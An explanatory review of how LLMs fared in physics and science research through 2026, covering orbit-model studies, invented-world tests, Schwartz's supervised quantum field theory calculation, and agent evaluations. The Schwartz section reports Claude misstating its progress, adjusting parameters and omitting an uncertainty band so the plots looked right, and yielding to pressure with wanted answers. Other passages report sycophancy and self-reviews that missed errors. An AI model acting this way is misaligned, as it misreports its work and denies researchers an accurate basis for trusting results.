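Siegel's final conclusion, that an LLM's talk about physics has "no physical merit", doesn't follow from either test. By his own standard, an idea's merit depends on its predictions and whether they survive checking, regardless of who or what proposed it. He could justifiably draw the narrower conclusion that a chatbot's approval does not count as a check, which is enough to discredit Kalanick's method.

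### Why the orbit model failed

Two groups published explanations in February 2026. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the model's design. Sorting coordinates into 7,000 bins hides which bins are close together in space, and the original transformer had only partly learned this in training. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate the distances needed to calculate forces.

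They fed in ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how much of the past the model could use. Given 100 earlier positions, it formed an internal record of the ellipse's shape (R² about 0.998) and a rougher one of the force (about 0.9). Given only the last two, it represented the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. There is a good reason for this. Over a short interval Δt,

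next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

so a model that has just two positions must find the acceleration, and hence the force, to predict the third. With a long record it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

The "Keplerian" version also predicted better. Training for prediction alone therefore does little to steer a model toward Newton's laws, which supports Siegel's argument. But a simple design change reversed the result, so the failure isn't a fixed limit of transformers. However, limiting the model to two positions relied heavily on already knowing the answer. Every simulated star also had the same mass, so the model never had to learn how the force depends on mass.

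Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, questioned the measurement. They repeated the orbit experiment and argued that the extra training on forces had damaged what the model had already learned. When they left the model unchanged and fitted a weighted sum of its internal values to the force, the result correlated at 0.91 with the true force on unfamiliar systems. The same method gave 0.45 when applied to the raw coordinates and 0.05 when applied to the model after the extra training. The extra training data contained only one stellar mass, which may have led the model to discard information it needed elsewhere.

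Their recovery of Newton's law is less convincing. The best formula had a 1/r² term plus extra sine terms, and another candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), makes gravity grow stronger with distance. Vafa and colleagues had already argued that a model may not use the information researchers can extract from it. Both groups could be right if the original model represented the force in some form but made little use of it when learning a new task.

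Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, returned to the problem in November with a transformer of almost the same size. They trained it further on 25 force values per orbit and measured how closely its predicted forces matched the correct direction. The plain version scored 0.337, where 1 is perfect, meaning its forces pointed about 70° off. Using positions relative to the star and adding a training goal for how the model's internal state changes over time raised the score to 0.544, or about 57° off. That result was still far from Newton's law, and it came from a single training run.

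They had more success with the orbits themselves. When they trained the model to report angular momentum too, its forecasts improved in all five matched runs, and the average squared error fell from 0.86 to 0.14. The added training helped because angular momentum stays constant throughout an orbit, which is equivalent to Kepler's second law.

### LLMs in invented worlds

Researchers have also designed fairer tests of LLMs, using altered physical laws that the models can't recall. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, described phenomena in everyday language and had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro work out the rules, state them precisely and predict new cases. The models together passed 6 of 15 trials in a world where force sets an object's speed instead of its acceleration (F = mv), 6 of 15 in a world based on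 Aristotle's mechanics, and none of 15 in a more complicated invented world. In the invented world, they almost always predicted the right direction of change but often got the amount wrong because they reverted to ordinary physics.

Zhang also had each model review its own work. In at least two-thirds of the trials that contained an error, the model reported none. This is good evidence for Siegel's warning about confident imitation, and it comes from models released well after his essay.

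LLMs do better when they can experiment and calculate. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 LLMs a programming tool and 118 problems from published science. In one part of the test, they altered a published formula and hid it inside a simulator, and the LLM had to choose its own measurements and find the altered formula. GPT-6 averaged 72%, GPT-5.5 58% and the much older GPT-4o-mini 33%. The published formula alone would score 50%, and that formula plus most of the new terms would score 75%. So GPT-6 typically found a good part of a law that isn't in any textbook, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs can only describe.

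In the other part, the LLMs proposed formulas for real data, and the researchers scored each one for fit and for scientific validity, such as obeying known physical limits. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also the more valid only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. In one nuclear-physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

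## August 2025 to December 2026: replies and new results

Siegel's essay on vibe physics was well received on Science Forums, a discussion site where amateurs post theories and regular members criticise them. Eise, in *How LLMs lead crackpots astray*, advised fellow members to be generally sceptical of Siegel, but called this essay a must-read for anyone there who was using an LLM to support a new theory. Another member said the forum had long had visitors who announce new physics and ask for help with the maths as if that were a detail, and that they now use AI to pad out their ideas. A third worried that pay-to-publish journals would print such theories and that later LLMs would train on them.

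One member disputed part of Siegel's case, saying that most newer models had dealt with sycophancy. When somebody asked whether chatbots ever contradict their users, Eise asked ChatGPT 5 to support the view that time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks in relativity, is inconsistent. It didn't at first, and when he asked outright for arguments, it kept calling them a sceptic's view. That is better than ChatGPT did on Hubble's boxing in 2023. But relativity, like 2 + 2, is an easy case that the training data cover thoroughly, whereas Kalanick kept pressing chatbots about ideas that have no textbook answer.

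Eise then asked ChatGPT how it distinguished good sources from bad ones. It produced a scorecard that gave a science site 97 out of 100 and a crackpot site 10, and offered to run another test. The scores impressed him, though an LLM can plausibly describe a method it did not use. He also noticed that ChatGPT kept prompting him to continue the conversation, as Siegel had warned.

### Independent warnings

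Matthew von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who now works as a science journalist, discussed "vibe physics" without mentioning Siegel. In 4gravitons' *Microdosing Vibe Physics*, he argued that physicists have always relied on a kind of vibe. Nobody has time to test every theory against all the data, so physicists guess which theories and evidence deserve attention, and years of specialised work make their guesses good. He thought LLMs were great at vibes and awful at checking, so people who do vibe physics have it the wrong way round when they supply the vibes themselves and leave the checking to the LLM. One reader, who had spent six months doing vibe physics with ChatGPT and Grok, commented that the praise was psychologically addictive and asked for a physicist to act as a mentor.

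A guide on the discussion site LessWrong, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, is also independent of Siegel's essay. Its title is nearly as blunt as his verdict, but the guide gives readers a way to test their ideas. It advises them to take the idea to a leading LLM with which they have never discussed it, and to decide beforehand how they will react to the answer. If the idea survives, the guide recommends turning it into a quantitative hypothesis, publishing its predictions, and then running an experiment that could prove it wrong.

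The advice to consult another LLM is hard to reconcile with von Hippel's view that LLMs can't check things, but a second LLM can still help as a filter. Suppose again that one in 10,000 amateur breakthroughs is real, and that a fresh LLM with a sceptical prompt approves 80% of the real ones and 5% of the mistaken ones. Its approval would raise the chance that an idea is right to about 1 in 600. That is far more informative than approval from a chatbot that the user has repeatedly pressed to agree, but almost all the approved ideas would still be wrong, which is why the experiment matters. The guide's standard is stricter than that of science itself, since a theory can also be valuable for explaining existing measurements, but the extra strictness seems sensible for someone whom a chatbot has misled.

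Von Hippel returned to the subject in autumn 2026, after readers began sending him their own AI-assisted discoveries. On 4gravitons, he told them that writing to him was evidence against their ideas. He argued that only a few specialists can judge any given idea in physics, and that anyone who reads papers in the area knows who they are.

### A false Saturn and an older argument

Siegel extended his complaint to image generators in a Big Think essay about a fake picture of Saturn. The Cassini spacecraft, which orbited the planet from 2004 to 2017, photographed a six-sided jet stream, about 32,000 km across, around the north pole. The fake imitates a Cassini image but has eight sides, which is enough to show that it isn't real. Siegel lists six other faults, including a purple swirl, clouds that are too regular, and sharp corners where the real ones are rounded. He also counts the storm's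 dark centre as a fault, though earlier in the essay he describes the real storm as having a dark "eye".

His better point is that a generated picture can't serve as a measurement of Saturn, even if it has the right number of sides. Cassini's pictures are measurements because light from Saturn produced them, and scientists compared shots from 2012 and 2016 to follow the pole's change from blue to yellow. Siegel also claims that most people can't tell real images from generated ones. He may be right, but he gives no evidence for it, and one bad picture doesn't show how often generators make such mistakes.

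In the last week of May 2026, Siegel reissued an essay in *Starts With A Bang* on why scientists resist new ideas, now called *Yes, scientists can be hostile to new ideas. So should you*. He introduces it by remarking that many people, "now with LLM assistance", regularly claim revolutionary discoveries. His argument, which predates chatbots, is that an accepted theory has survived many tests, and a rival has to do at least as well before it deserves much attention. LLMs mainly change the workload, since theories are now quicker to write up but experts have no more time to read them.

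In *Why science resists change*, the newsletter that carried the essay, Siegel (2026) wrote that scientists are "the right amount of hostile" to new ideas and promised readers more "human-written" science news. One reader recommended the "Decreasing Universe Theory" in reply. Siegel does not seem to have written since then about professional physicists' use of LLMs, which had begun to produce publishable results.

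### Schwartz and Claude

Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, spent the last two weeks of December 2025 supervising Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in quantum field theory. He described the work on Anthropic's website. He allowed himself only text prompts, edited no files, and pasted in none of his own calculations. He picked a problem he was confident he could solve alone, of the sort he would give a second-year graduate student.

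The problem concerns the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. Physicists describe its shape with the C-parameter,

C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁),

where the three λs measure how the momentum is shared among three perpendicular directions and add up to 1. If only three particles come out, conservation of momentum keeps them in one plane, so λ₃ = 0 and C can't exceed 3 × ½ × ½ = 3/4. Going higher takes at least four particles. The simplest prediction therefore stops abruptly at 3/4, and the usual corrections go wrong near that point, which physicists call the Sudakov shoulder.

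They go wrong because each further correction brings in higher powers of a quantity like x = α ln²|C − 3/4|, where α, the strength of the strong force, is about 0.12. At 0.01 from the shoulder, x is about 2.5. In a simplified version of the problem, the first two terms of the series are 1 − x, or about −1.5, but a correction factor for a rate can't be negative. The whole series adds up to e^(−x), or about 0.08. Schwartz wanted Claude to sum the series for the real formula in this way, which is called resummation.

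No leading model could write the paper from a single prompt. Schwartz therefore had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 draw up a plan of 102 tasks, which Claude worked through one at a time, keeping a written summary of each. Claude reported that it had finished the first stage when it had done only 7 of that stage's 14 tasks. By the third day it had produced a professional-looking 20-page draft, with plots that matched the simulations.

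When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. For a later plot, he had asked for a band showing three kinds of uncertainty, but Claude left one out because it looked too large, and then smoothed the curve. When he asked it to verify formulas, it wrote documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. Schwartz wrote that it faked results in the hope that he wouldn't notice, though the motive is his guess.

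The worst mistake was in the factorization formula, which splits the prediction into factors for the violent collision, the jets of particles and the low-energy radiation. Claude had taken the formula unchanged from a different physical system, and everything later in the paper depended on it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the mistake at first. He needed hours to confirm it, and Claude then derived the correct formula after one prompt.

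He caught other errors with checks standard in the field. For example, a physical prediction must not depend on the arbitrary energy scale chosen for the calculation, and the resummed formula must reproduce the ordinary series when expanded. Claude failed to identify which checks to make, but could do each in about five minutes once told. He also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's work. This caught some mistakes, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between three independent checks would be.

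*Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* came out on 5 January 2026, after about 110 drafts. It removes the false spike at the shoulder and gives numerical predictions that physicists can compare with collider data. Schwartz estimated that he would have needed three to five months without AI, which makes the project roughly 7 to 11 times faster. His own figure was ten.

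The finished paper has physical merit by Siegel's standard, because it makes quantitative predictions that measurements can contradict. The way it was produced also strongly supports his argument about expertise. Schwartz noted that under pressure Claude would eventually give him the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it was justified. Kalanick had mistaken the same behavior for progress, but Schwartz could tell the difference because he could do the calculation himself.

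He thinks LLMs mainly lack "taste", a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, though at the meeting Physics World covered he predicted that AI may learn to ask good questions within a decade. The astrophysicist David Hogg is less impressed. He calls LLMs "text-interpolators" and objects to confusing them with scientists, according to *David Hogg on why we do astrophysics in the face of LLMs* (2026). This is close to Siegel's view, but Hogg argues against both banning LLMs from astrophysics and letting them take it over.

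### A formula for gluons

A month after Schwartz's paper, a result appeared in which an LLM supplied a central step. Gluons carry the strong force, and each has plus helicity if its spin points along its motion or minus helicity if it points against it. Physicists calculate a number called an amplitude to find how likely gluons are to interact in a given way. They had generally assumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero when one gluon has minus helicity and all the others have plus.

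Andrew Strominger of Harvard, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara suspected that there were exceptions. Guevara worked out expressions for these exceptions, but they were extremely complicated and the group could not simplify them. An attempt with ChatGPT in spring 2025 failed. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, Strominger took the problem to OpenAI at the start of 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an unreleased model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week analyzing the solution, checking it by hand and writing it up.

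*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) gives the result as a compact formula for one minus-helicity gluon decaying into any number of plus-helicity gluons. The formula holds for a special alignment of the momenta that ordinary particles in a collider can't have, so it matters for what it reveals about the theory's structure.

Alexandru Lupsasca, who works for OpenAI, called it the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Anthropic (2026), a competitor, was less enthusiastic, pointing out that the main physical result, that these amplitudes are not zero, would have been interesting without the simple formula, and that spotting structure in long expressions is what LLMs do best. That seems a fair division of the credit, since the physicists chose the question and found the exception, and the first model found the pattern.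 The 12-hour proof is harder to reconcile with Siegel's claim that AI describes without deriving, although the model derived it within a theory that people had written down decades earlier.

### Agents that ignore their evidence

Schwartz and Strominger are leading experts who reported projects that worked. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues took a broader sample in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), running AI agents (LLMs connected to tools) more than 25,000 times in eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. In one task, the agent had to choose experiments to identify the ions in a solution.

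The researchers then labelled the steps in a sample of runs with categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence and change of mind. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* gives the sample size as 619 runs. The agent made a claim that it never tested in 53% of these runs, and in 68% it gathered a result but carried on without using it. It revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%.

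The 26% figure is a share of all runs, including any in which the agent's first guess was right and it had nothing to revise, so agents probably responded to contrary evidence more often than that. Ignored evidence was most common in routine procedures, at 82%, where it may do little harm, but it also occurred in 60% of the runs that required forming and testing hypotheses, where it matters most. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under test, to do the labelling, which is a weakness of the study.

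The other two were GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120b, so the figures can't be applied directly to the models of late 2026. However, the team found that stronger models solved more problems but did not reason noticeably more scientifically. The software around the LLM accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested the same weakness by giving agents 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. They repeated each question with the relevant evidence deleted, and again with it altered to favour a different answer. Agents running on Claude got 95% right with the original data, but still got 83% right with no data. Just 41% of the time, an agent answered correctly, reacted when the evidence was deleted, and followed it when it was altered. In one run, the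 agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data but chose it anyway as "the only option left".

A biologist whose data contradicted a well-known fact about a gene might reasonably keep the textbook answer and suspect the data, though a careful one would say so. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names in ten of the tasks, agents followed the altered evidence 93% of the time, up from 58%. The agents could evidently read the data, but what they had learned in training often overrode it. This is a problem for research because discoveries are most valuable when they contradict the existing literature.

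### Physics in autumn 2026

Von Hippel had meanwhile set AI companies a challenge. In a 4gravitons post called *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field*, he said he would start to worry when AI solved one of the big outstanding problems in scattering amplitudes, his old specialty. One such problem was to calculate a six-particle amplitude to nine loops in N = 4 super Yang–Mills theory, a highly symmetrical relative of the theory of the strong force. Each loop makes the answer more precise, but the work typically grows exponentially or faster with the number of loops. He expected that nobody could reach nine loops with an academic's computers without a new method.

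Staff at Anthropic read the post and did the calculation for about $1,000 with Claude Science, a product that other scientists can use. The calculation turned out not to need a new method, and Claude followed one that physicists had refined over several papers. Another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. Von Hippel concluded that current systems can carry out a difficult known procedure without much guidance, and doubted that they could have six months earlier. Anthropic paid him to write about the result, but he kept control of what he wrote. He had not seen the model's logs.

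OpenAI then announced a more ambitious result about Yang–Mills theory, which describes every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists have used the theory successfully for decades with approximations and simulations, but mathematicians had never shown that an exact version exists. OpenAI asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to assemble a team to examine its solution, and the team decided not to release the solution until they had checked and explained it. In his post on the announcement, von Hippel wrote that the result was probably sound, but stressed that even if the mathematics was correct, physicists would still have to judge whether the object in the proof really represents Yang–Mills theory.

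The mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence against the claim that LLMs can't generalize beyond their training data. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced progress on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American, in *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and seemed to have got one. That autumn OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and announced answers to hundreds of other open problems. None of those answers were in any training set. When a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can confirm that every step follows from the axioms, however the author found it. As von Hippel explains,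 companies can also use Lean to mark millions of practice attempts automatically, which helps explain why LLMs have improved faster in mathematics than elsewhere. A computer can't check a theory of nature this way, because the theory also has to match observations. Newton's law of gravity implies that a lone planet moves in an ellipse, and a computer can verify that proof completely. But Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law allows, even after accounting for the pull of the other planets, and astronomers could only discover that by watching Mercury.
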